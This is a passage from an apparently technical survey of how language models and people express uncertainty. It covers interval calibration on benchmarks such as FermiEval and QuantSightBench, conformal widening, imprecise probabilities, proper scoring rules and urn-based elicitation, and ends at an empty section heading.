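Researchers can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by fixing the margin and asking for the probability that the true value falls within it, as Michael and colleagues did for ages at death in LifeEval. The true average probabilities of being within one year and within twenty years both fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 12 years. The models' average answers imply a standard deviation of about 3 years for the one-year margin and about 16 for the twenty-year margin, so no single normal distribution fits them. This calculation is rough because it uses averages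 over many ages and both sexes, but the true probabilities are averaged over the same cases and still give similar standard deviations at both margins. A width calculated from one stated probability would therefore depend heavily on which margin the researcher chose.

### Overprecision in people

Psychologists have long known that people's intervals are too narrow, which they call overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh to predict the city's high temperature one month ahead. Their 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. When the participants gave the two bounds separately, as a temperature they were 95% sure was too low and one they were 95% sure was too high, the resulting intervals also contained the actual temperature 74% of the time.

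The proposed remedy is to divide the whole range of possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% interval, the researchers started from the most probable bin and added neighbouring bins until the total reached 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary. These intervals contained the actual temperature 88% of the time. They averaged 32 degrees Fahrenheit wide, against 24 for the ordinary intervals, but their midpoints weren't significantly closer to the actual temperature, so the method seems to have widened people's ranges without improving their guesses.

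In a second experiment with 116 online participants, ordinary 90% intervals for the temperature in Washington contained the true value only 29% of the time, compared with 74% for intervals built from bins. The researchers' choice of bins also affected the width of those intervals.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, question whether filling in the bins makes people less confident. A form with a box for every possible outcome may lead people to put some probability in each, even for outcomes they consider impossible, which would widen the interval without changing what they believe. In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence the same way, by asking how likely their best guess was to be close enough. Filling in the bins usually increased this confidence and sometimes left it unchanged,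 although it also widened the intervals in most of the studies that compared interval widths.

In one of these studies, American football fans predicted a team's score and came within five points 37.7% of the time. On average, they estimated their chance of doing so at 60.5%, and those who had filled in the bins gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than those who had given neither bins nor an interval. People's willingness to bet on their guess had almost no correlation with the width of their ordinary 90% intervals (−0.05), but it had a correlation of 0.28 with their stated probability of being close enough. An interval and a stated probability can therefore indicate different levels of confidence in the same person, and a method that widens intervals may not lower confidence in the best guess.

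### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth achieves 90% coverage without conveying anything. The Winkler score, named after the statistician Robert Winkler, penalizes both width and misses:

$$S=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\;0,\;y-U)$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 minus the requested level. Lower scores are better. At 90%, $\alpha=0.1$, so every unit by which the truth lies outside the interval costs 20. Suppose the answer is a power of ten and the model gives 3 to 5, meaning between 1,000 and 100,000. If the true exponent is 8, the score is $2+20\times3=62$. An interval from 2 to 9 would have scored 7. If the true exponent had been 4, the narrow interval would have done better, with 2 against 7.

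The multiplier $2/\alpha$ makes honesty the best policy. Raising the upper bound by a small amount $\varepsilon$ always adds $\varepsilon$ in width, and it saves $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ whenever the truth lies above the bound. The expected saving equals the cost when

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\Pr(y>U)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(y>U)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

By the same reasoning, the best lower bound leaves a probability of $\alpha/2$ below it. A 90% interval therefore has the lowest expected score when it leaves 5% of the probability on each side.

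The penalty per unit rises from 20 at 90% to 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%, so scores at different confidence levels aren't comparable. When answers differ greatly in magnitude, researchers usually compute the score on a log scale, because one question about a national budget would otherwise outweigh hundreds about percentages.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that few people know. Its benchmark, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question asks how much force a player exerts on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour, and the reference answer is 3, meaning $10^3$ newtons. The paper used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing.

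The researchers requested intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, all cheap models even in 2025. The prompt allowed brief reasoning and required two whole numbers at the end, the exponents of the lower and upper bounds. Models were told to give the same number twice if they placed the requested probability on a single power of ten.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. Coverage hardly changed as the requested level rose. For GPT-4o mini, coverage was 63% for the 90% intervals, 59% for the 95% intervals and 64% for the 99% intervals. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the dip at 95% may be noise. Open models, including Qwen2.5-32B, were also overconfident.

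GPT-4o mini's Winkler score at 99% was 237.57, nearly all of it from penalties. The penalty is 200 points for each power of ten by which an interval misses the answer, so the average miss over all 500 questions was a little more than one power of ten. Only about a third of the intervals missed, and those misses averaged about three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000.

Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. Epstein and colleagues list a question about how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with the reference answer 13, as a power of ten. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the number is around $4\times10^{14}$, and an interval from 14 to 15 would count as a miss despite being right. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, and they would have to be very common to explain a coverage of 65%.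 But they would limit coverage at every requested level, which is the pattern the benchmark found.

The researchers also derived intervals from token probabilities, but only for GPT-4o mini, because the other models' interfaces didn't provide enough of them. They asked for the exponent as a single whole number and rescaled the probabilities of the most likely first tokens to add up to 1. They then collected exponents, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the requested level. The lowest and highest exponents collected became the bounds. If 6 has a probability of 0.50, 7 has 0.30, 9 has 0.12 and 8 has 0.08, a 90% interval needs 6, 7 and 9 and runs from 6 to 9. This works like the bin method, but with the model's token probabilities instead of a person's judgments. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o mini, and its last column gives the scores after conformal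 widening, a correction fitted on the calibration questions.

| Requested level | Coverage, asked directly | Coverage, token probabilities | Winkler score, asked directly | Winkler score, token probabilities | Winkler score, conformal widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

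Token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the requested levels, but at 90% the Winkler score got worse. Although the intervals contained the truth more often, they must have been so wide, or missed by so much when they missed, that they were less useful overall. Token probabilities also scored worse than conformal widening at every level.

### Widening intervals until they cover the truth

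Split-conformal prediction corrects intervals using questions with known answers, without any assumption about why they are too narrow. For each calibration question, Epstein and colleagues computed how far the truth lay outside the model's interval:

$$s_i=\max(L_i-y_i,\;y_i-U_i)$$

The score $s_i$ is positive when interval $i$ misses the truth and zero or negative otherwise. If we extend every interval by $q$ on both sides, interval $i$ contains the truth exactly when $s_i\le q$. To reach 90% coverage on the calibration questions, $q$ must be at least as large as 90% of the scores.

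New questions require a small adjustment. Suppose a new question comes from the same source as the $n$ calibration questions, so that any ordering of the $n+1$ questions is equally likely (statisticians call this exchangeability). Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. If $q$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, the new score is at most $q$ with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$. The smallest $k$ that guarantees the requested level is

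$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

With 500 calibration questions and a level of 99%, $k=496$, so $q$ is the fifth-largest score. If $q$ were 2, the interval 3 to 5 would become 1 to 7.

After this correction, coverage was close to the requested level for all three models. Averaged over the models, the Winkler score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, and the method widens every interval by the same constant. Suppose a model answers 500 easy and 500 hard questions with intervals of equal width. All the easy intervals contain the true value, but only 100 of the hard ones do. The other 400 miss, 100 each by one, two, three and four powers of ten. Coverage is therefore 60%. Extending every interval by three powers of ten at each end raises it to exactly 90%, with 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones.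 The easy intervals are now six powers of ten wider than necessary, and the hard questions still can't be identified from the widths. *PRecover 1.0* (2026), which uses conformal intervals in a machine-learning problem unrelated to language models, warns that coverage can fall below the nominal level on subsets of the data for this reason. Recalibrating confidence scores has the same limitation.

The correction can instead scale with each interval's width. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, divided each error by the width of the model's interval, found the conformal value $q$ of these ratios, and replaced the interval by

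$$\hat y\pm q\,(U-L)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's best guess. An interval that was twice as wide as another stays twice as wide, so the correction preserves whatever the model knew about the difficulty of each question. It can't help if all the widths are the same, and it fails for an interval of zero width, which the FermiEval prompt explicitly allowed.

Hobor and colleagues found that $q$ was typically between 2 and 5, and they describe this as widening the intervals by a factor of 2 to 5. But the new interval has a width of $2q(U-L)$, so the factor is between 4 and 10. They recommend at least 15 calibration answers for each combination of model and subject. Fifteen is too few at the 95% level, because $k$ would be 16. The guarantee requires at least 19. With 30 answers, the most in any of their groups, $q$ is the largest ratio in the group and therefore depends on one answer.

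### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Why would coverage stay near 65% whatever level the prompt requests? Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers but works from only part of it each time. They call this the perception tunnel. In each reply, the model uses a slice that holds a share $b$ of the total probability, at a random position, and treats it as the whole. Asked for a 90% interval, it leaves out 5% of the slice at each end. The interval then contains a share

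$$b\,(1-\alpha)$$

of the full distribution. If the full distribution is itself calibrated, this is also the coverage.

With $b=0.65$, the predicted coverage is 0.585 at 90%, 0.62 at 95% and 0.64 at 99%. GPT-4o mini's figures were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.64, all within about two standard errors of the predictions. But a coverage of 0.62 at every level fits equally well, so GPT-4o mini's intervals may not have depended on the requested level at all. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for 50% intervals. The tunnel predicts a coverage of about 0.33 for these, whereas coverage would stay near 0.62 if the requested level had no effect.

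The hypothesis also implies that repeated queries with $b=0.65$ and a level of 90% should give lower bounds anywhere between the 3.25th and the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution, depending on the position of the slice. The 5th percentile of these lower bounds is at $3.25+0.05\times35=5$, which is the correct position for the lower bound of a calibrated 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method gives the correct lower and upper bounds for any $b$. One could therefore ask the same question many times and form an interval from the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, without knowing $b$.

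They didn't test this remedy. At the 99% level, estimating the 0.5th percentile of the lower bounds would take hundreds of replies per question. The remedy also depends on the full distribution being right. If a model has learned a false figure, repeating the question won't reveal that. A small experiment could still test the hypothesis. If it is correct, the bounds should vary considerably from one reply to the next, so a model that keeps giving nearly the same interval and keeps missing the true value doesn't fit it.

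### Intervals from newer models

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the silver deficit in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles from before the forecast period and then gave 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company. These figures can't be compared directly with FermiEval's, because forecasts depend on events nobody could have known about as well as on what the model knows.

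Unlike GPT-4o mini on FermiEval, newer models clearly respond to the requested confidence level. Removing the level from the prompt lowered coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals as the level rose from 80% to 95%, but not enough to keep the gap between requested and actual coverage from growing. The perception tunnel predicts a growing gap, equal to $(1-b)$ times the requested level, but any tendency to widen intervals too little would also produce one.

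Hobor and colleagues found much worse coverage when they asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics about personality, health and jobs. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models did better, with Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. One question asks what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness and requests "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase refers to the survey's sampling error, which is small when there are hundreds of respondents. A model that imitates such reports would give a narrow interval even if it had little idea of the percentage. Hobor and colleagues didn't compare wordings, so this explanation is untested. The models also guessed far too low on the American health questions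 (a median of 18.0%, when the true median was 40.3%), and a narrow interval around a biased guess will nearly always miss the true value.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve coverage. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, it widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage for Opus 4.5 rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Access to data doesn't guarantee good intervals either. *CausalDS* (2026) had models analyse datasets and give 95% intervals for causal effects. Every model's coverage was below 95% on both exams, although one exam had only seven such tasks per run.

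Intervals are more useful if they are wider on questions where the model's guess is further off. Qin and Andriushchenko found this tendency in all 11 models, though its strength varied a lot. Coverage still wasn't steady, as most models' intervals covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of values above 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide overall but covered only 68% of values, so much of the extra width was on questions that didn't need it.

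Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked for more than an interval. Six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, had to give a whole probability distribution for each of 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in print, such as the average weight of American adults with a certain combination of conditions. The researchers scored each distribution $F$ with the continuous ranked probability score:

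$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge y]\bigr)^2dx$$

This amounts to a Brier score for the claim "the value is at most $x$", added up over every $x$. Their baseline was the distribution a statistician could derive from five randomly chosen records. The best model's error was 2.42 times the baseline's for job statistics, 1.17 times for health and 0.99 times for company finance. In all three subjects, the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow distribution was only weak evidence of a good estimate.

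## Asking for a lower and an upper probability

A model can give an interval for a probability, just as it can for a date or a count. For example, it can report a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 0.8 that its answer is right, instead of a single probability of 0.65. The bounds are meant to be the smallest and largest defensible values. Statisticians call such probabilities imprecise and use them to express a distinction that a single number can't, between knowing that two outcomes are equally likely and having no idea which is more likely.

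Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, measured this difference with bags of 100 green and yellow chips. Students learned the results of some earlier draws from each bag, with every chip put back before the next draw. The researchers inferred bounds on the probability of green from the bets the students preferred. The median bounds were 0.18 and 0.80 after two green chips in four draws, and 0.45 and 0.55 after 50 in 100. The natural single estimate is one half in both cases, which may be all that someone who must bet immediately needs. Someone who can see more draws first should care about the difference, because a few draws could change the first estimate a lot but hardly change the second.

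Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, applied the idea to language models. (This is a different group from the one that defined expected accuracy.) In one of their examples, the question is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, and the options are England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India. England and Wales hosted it together. A model may give each of them 0.5 because it has learned that both answers are equally good, or because it has no information about the tournament and is splitting its guess. With intervals, the model could give both answers 0.45 to 0.55 in the first case and 0.1 to 0.9 in the second.

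Formally, the model has a set $\mathcal C$ of probability distributions that it considers defensible, called a credal set. The bounds for a candidate answer $y$ are the extremes over that set:

$$\underline p(y)=\min_{p\in\mathcal C}p(y),\qquad \overline p(y)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C}p(y)$$

An ordinary probability is the special case in which $\mathcal C$ has one member. Yang and colleagues use "first-order" for uncertainty that comes from the question itself (aleatoric) and "second-order" for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge (epistemic).

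### Four prompts

To measure first-order uncertainty, Yang and colleagues ask for betting prices. The model sees a list of candidate answers and names the most it would pay for a bet on each, where a bet pays \$1 if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prices must add up to exactly \$1, and a program repeats the request until they do. The idea comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. If exactly one candidate is correct and a bettor's prices add up to \$1.20, an opponent can sell the bettor every bet, collect \$1.20 and pay out only \$1. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the prices,

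$$H=-\sum_{y}b(y)\log b(y)$$

where $b(y)$ is the price for answer $y$. It is zero when one answer gets the whole dollar and highest when all answers get the same price.

The prompt also tells the model to maximize its expected profit, but this gives it no reason to be honest. If it bought every bet at its own price, its expected profit would be

$$\sum_y p(y)-\sum_y b(y)=\sum_y p(y)-1$$

which is the same for any prices that add up to \$1. The method therefore relies on the model knowing what a fair price is. The limit of \$1 also doesn't suit questions with several correct answers. If England and Wales both count as correct, both bets pay, and each is worth \$1. A price of \$0.50 is then a share of the credit and not the probability that the answer is correct.

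The most direct way to elicit second-order uncertainty is to prompt the model for a lower and an upper probability for every candidate. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1. The upper probabilities should add up to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution fits under them, but the program doesn't check this.

Another method collects several probabilities for each candidate answer, one from each run or from each of several models, and uses the lowest and highest as the bounds. If five runs give England 0.5, 0.6, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.55, its interval is 0.45 to 0.70. Adding runs can widen this interval but never narrow it, so intervals from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. The prompt is also worded in terms of how likely the answer is to be given as a response to the question. Read literally, that is the probability that someone produces the answer, not the probability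 that it is true.

The last prompt asks the model to rate how possible each candidate is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and how possible it is that the correct answer isn't on the list. These scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a model can rate three answers fully plausible, or give "none of the above" a high score without lowering the others. To measure the uncertainty of one chosen answer, the researchers take the possibility that it is correct and the possibility that it isn't, and divide the smaller by the larger. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.33.

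### Turning the bounds into one score

Yang and colleagues summarize the bounds with a measure called maximum mean imprecision. It is the widest gap between upper and lower probability for any set $A$ of candidates:

$$\text{MMI}=\max_{A}\bigl(\overline P(A)-\underline P(A)\bigr)$$

For a single answer, this is the width of its interval, $\overline p(y)-\underline p(y)$. With ten candidates there are 1,024 possible sets, so for a whole list the researchers use an upper limit that is easier to compute:

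$$\text{MMI}\le 1-\sum_{y}\underline p(y)$$

Lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 0.7, so the score is 0.3. This is the amount of probability the model hasn't assigned to any candidate.

This score doesn't use the upper probabilities. If they are 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.35, any one candidate could receive the whole uncommitted 0.3, and the exact MMI is also 0.3. If they are 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, no candidate can receive more than 0.1 of it, and the probability of any group of candidates can vary by at most 0.1. The exact MMI is then 0.1, but the score is still 0.3. An incomplete list of candidates can also raise the score. For open-ended questions the model writes the list itself, and it may leave some probability uncommitted only because the correct answer might not be on the list.

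When the researchers want to know whether one particular answer is correct, they use the width of its interval instead. The width says nothing about the level of the probability, since 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.0 to 0.1 are equally narrow. In practice the two are related, because an upper probability can't exceed 1:

$$\overline p(y)-\underline p(y)\le 1-\underline p(y)$$

A wide interval always has a low lower probability, so some of the information that the width gives about an answer may come only from that low probability.

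### Separating noise from ignorance

For factual questions, nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be. Yang and colleagues therefore built a task in which they controlled two sources of uncertainty separately. GPT-5 mini saw pairs of strings and had to infer the rule that turned one into the other. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers also changed each output letter to lower case with probability $p$, so an example might show RnCCy, but the grader ignored case. More examples should reduce the model's uncertainty about the rule, but not about which letters will be lower case.

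The researchers first kept the number of examples at 80 and raised $p$ from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty in a directly stated confidence (1 minus the confidence) both rose roughly in proportion to $p$. The intervals hardly changed, whether the model stated them or the researchers built them from several runs. Possibility scores rose somewhat and then levelled off. The researchers then fixed $p$ at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. The intervals narrowed as the model made fewer errors, but the uncertainty in its stated confidence remained high.

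The stated confidence may have been more sensible than it looks. At $p=0.25$, a four-letter output is entirely in capitals with probability $0.75^4\approx0.32$. A model that had worked out the rule perfectly but thought case mattered would be right to state a confidence of 32%, however many examples it saw. That confidence would look far too low if the grader ignored case. The comparison is therefore fair to stated confidence only if the model knew how the grader treated case. The intervals are still informative, because they changed with the number of examples and not with the noise. But the test covers only one model and one rule, with 25 runs at each setting.

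### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The main test used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on the questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, two open-ended datasets, that have a single correct answer. The researchers drew 200 questions per dataset and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the mean AUROC. Top-4 is the Top-K prompt with four guesses.

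| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Top-4 | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Stated interval | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Interval from five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
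| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

For Gemini, the stated interval improved on the single probability by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three datasets. Compared with Top-4 instead, the gain was about half as large on MMLU-Pro and nearly as large on AmbigQA. For GPT-5, the differences from the single probability were 0.003, 0.013 and −0.004, which amounts to no improvement. Building intervals from five runs required five times as many replies. It gave the best results for GPT-5 but the worst in the table for Gemini on AmbigQA. The stated interval had the best average rank of the ten methods tested and cost about as much as other prompts that ask for a number.

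Even the Gemini results need some caution. The standard deviations over the five repeats were mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, but if 40 of 200 answers are wrong, the choice of questions alone gives an AUROC near 0.75 a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. Comparing methods on the same questions cancels some of this error, and a gain on all three datasets is more convincing than a gain on one. Still, two models are too few to tell which kinds of model benefit.

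The gain could also come from breaking ties between answers, since two bounds offer more distinct values than one number. This could happen even if the model has no separate estimate of how reliable its probability is. Ranking the same answers by their lower bounds, or by the midpoints of their intervals, would show how much the width adds.

These AUROCs measure ranking, not calibration, so a width of 0.2 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues also compared their scores with a reference measure of model error, but again only by rank. To get a probability of being correct, a reader would still have to fit a mapping from widths to observed accuracy.

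One could instead check the bounds. Of the answers to which the model gives a lower probability of 0.6 and an upper probability of 0.8, between 60% and 80% should be right. But a model that always answers "between 0 and 1" passes this check, so a useful test must also reward narrow ranges, as with intervals for dates and counts.

### Questions with several correct answers

Yang and colleagues used the entropy of the betting prices to distinguish questions with several correct answers from questions with one. This had a higher AUROC than the three alternatives they tried, on both MAQA and AmbigQA and for both models. One alternative, asking directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous, worked less well on MAQA. Models may be better at recognizing that several particular answers would be acceptable than at judging the wording of a question in the abstract.

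They also compared the scores with a reference distribution $p^*$ over answers, estimated from how often each question and answer occur together in a large body of text. If $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, its total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(p^*,\hat p)=H(p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The cross-entropy on the left measures how poorly $\hat p$ predicts answers drawn from $p^*$. On the right, the entropy $H(p^*)$ remains even if $\hat p$ matches $p^*$ exactly, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $\hat p$ is from $p^*$. On MAQA, the betting-price score ranked pairs of questions in the same order as $H(p^*)$ 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predictions and 52% for a method that generates clarifications of the question. Interval scores generally agreed well with the divergence. But agreement with $p^*$ is only indirect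 evidence about truth, because $p^*$ comes from frequencies in text and can give a common misconception more weight than the correct answer.

When a question is ambiguous and the model also lacks knowledge, neither score is enough on its own. The scores are on different scales, so the researchers multiply them instead of adding them, which keeps the ranking the same if either score is multiplied by a constant. On the full AmbigQA set, this product separated right from wrong answers better than the baselines. But the product is zero whenever either score is zero, so a model that puts its whole dollar on one answer gets an uncertainty of zero even if its interval for that answer runs from 0 to 1.

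The grading makes the result harder to interpret. For each ambiguous question, the researchers accepted one reference answer and counted every other answer as wrong, including those that are correct under another reading. High uncertainty on such a question may correctly predict that the model's answer will differ from the reference answer, even when the model's answer is true.

### Which bound the model's answers follow

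When each answer has a single probability, the obvious rule is to choose the answer with the highest one. Intervals allow several rules. Suppose England has an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 and the United Kingdom has 0.2 to 0.8. Both intervals have a midpoint of 0.5. The maximin rule picks the answer with the highest lower probability, which is England, while the maximax rule picks the answer with the highest upper probability, which is the United Kingdom.

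On AmbigQA, the models' own answers matched the maximin choice more often than they matched the maximax choice, the answer with the highest single probability, or the answer with the highest probability averaged over clarifications of the question. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are consistent with a rational rule for imprecise probabilities.

The match doesn't show that the model applies such a rule. The model may give an answer a high lower bound because it has already chosen that answer. Ties could also favour maximin, because a model may give several answers an upper probability of 1, and maximax can't choose between them. The rules also take their numbers from different prompts, so some of the difference may come from how well each prompt works. A more informative test would collect the bounds before the model chooses and look at questions where the two bounds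 favour different answers.

### Why no score rewards honest bounds

For single probabilities, the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. As Abdellaoui and colleagues state the result, it rules out all continuous scores, which change only slightly when the reported bounds change slightly.

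If penalties change continuously with the reported bounds, no score can give a forecaster a strict reason to report every interval truthfully. Any score assigns each report one penalty if the answer is right and another if it is wrong. Suppose two reports have penalties of 0.2 and 0.6 for a right answer. Because a report has two bounds, there are two routes for moving gradually from the first report to the second that share only their endpoints. The penalty changes continuously, so each route contains a report with a penalty of exactly 0.4 for a right answer. Of these two different reports, the one with the lower penalty for a wrong answer is at least as good in both cases, so a forecaster who believes the other interval has no strict reason to report it. The argument fails for a single probability because there is only one route from one report to another.

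In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that one can't hold both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that sets of probabilities represent beliefs.

Scoring a single probability doesn't reveal the interval held by a forecaster whose belief is imprecise. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues work out what such a forecaster would report to get the best worst-case expected score. Under the Brier score, the forecaster reports 0.5 if the interval contains it, and otherwise the endpoint nearest to 0.5. An interval of 0.6 to 0.8 produces a report of 0.6, and an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 produces 0.5, the same report that someone who knows a coin is fair would give for heads.

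The same paper shows that an ordinary strictly proper score can still reveal the interval if the researcher learns every forecast that the forecaster considers acceptable. Under the Brier score, the best forecast for a probability of 0.6 is 0.6, and the same holds for every other probability. The forecasts that are best for at least one probability in the forecaster's set of probabilities therefore make up that same set, even if it has gaps. But the forecaster must list all of these forecasts, and scoring one of them doesn't ensure that the rest are honest.

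Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that a forecaster with several defensible probabilities often can't tell which report is best, and that the user of the forecast can resolve this by announcing how they will combine the probabilities. If the user announces that they will take the midpoint, an interval of 0.4 to 0.8 has the same effect as 0.6 to 0.6, so the forecaster has no reason to report the width. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user announce only a distribution over rules and draw one at random. Suppose the rules are "take the lower bound" and "take the upper bound", the selected probability gets a Brier score, and the forecaster evaluates each score with the probability that the same rule selects from its beliefs. The forecaster then does best by reporting both bounds honestly. This avoids the theorem because the forecaster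 no longer has to judge a report by the whole set of probabilities at once.

### Inferring the bounds from choices

The economists' solution is to replace the score with a series of choices. Their traditional method for eliciting a single probability uses an urn with a known mixture of red and blue balls. The researcher varies the mixture until a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on an event $E$. If this happens when 66% of the balls are red, the person's probability for $E$ is 0.66.

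The method breaks down if the person has an interval, because the result also depends on their attitude to ambiguity. In a common model of such choices, the matching share of red balls is

$$m(E)=\alpha\,\underline p(E)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline p(E)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. In an example from Abdellaoui and colleagues, a person's matching shares are 0.66 for an event and 0.26 for its opposite. An interval of 0.5 to 0.9 with $\alpha=0.6$ fits both numbers, but so does an interval of 0.65 to 0.75 with $\alpha=0.9$. Adding the two matching shares shows why:

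$$m(E)+m(\text{not }E)=1-(2\alpha-1)\bigl(\overline p(E)-\underline p(E)\bigr)$$

The total of 0.92 fixes only the product of caution and width, which is 0.08 in both cases. Two measurements can't determine three unknowns.

Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore use urns whose contents are only partly known. An urn might contain at least 50 red and at least 10 blue balls out of 100, with the colours of the other 40 unknown. The probability of drawing red is then between 0.5 and 0.9. They look for an urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on $E$ and betting on red, and also between betting against $E$ and betting on blue. The person's caution affects both bets in each comparison equally, so it cancels out unless $\alpha$ is exactly 0.5. The urn's interval for red is then the person's interval for $E$. To reward honest choices, the researchers pick one choice at random at the end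 and pay €20 if the chosen bet wins.

The researchers tried the method on 233 students in three experiments. In the experiment with the bags of chips, 80% of the students' intervals contained the probability that a standard Bayesian calculation would give. The researchers also had students state intervals directly, with different students using each method for a given bag. The table gives the median widths of the intervals.

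| Green chips in earlier draws | Width from choices | Width as stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues consider the two methods broadly similar in the aggregate and see some support for using stated intervals in large surveys, but note that stated intervals tend to be too wide when there is a lot of information. A more serious doubt comes from the half-green bags, where the median stated width was 0.50 whether students had seen 4 draws or 100. People may give a convenient interval when asked for one, even though their choices show that they took the evidence into account. GPT-5 mini's stated intervals narrowed with more examples, but that doesn't show their widths were right.

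A researcher could put the urn choices to a language model, but the payment that motivates a student gives no incentive to a model answering a prompt. Its replies would be another kind of stated uncertainty, with no guarantee of honesty. Incentives do matter when researchers train a model on its scores. If they reward its probability intervals with one continuous score, the model can replace some honest intervals with others that score at least as well whether its answer is right or wrong.

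## Asking for a second estimate

We can ask a model for an answer twice and compare the replies, rather than have it describe its own uncertainty with probabilities or bounds. The average of the two estimates may be closer to the truth than the first estimate alone, and experiments with people support this. A wide gap between the estimates may be a sign that neither is reliable, but simple algebra limits how informative the gap can be.

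### Two guesses by one person

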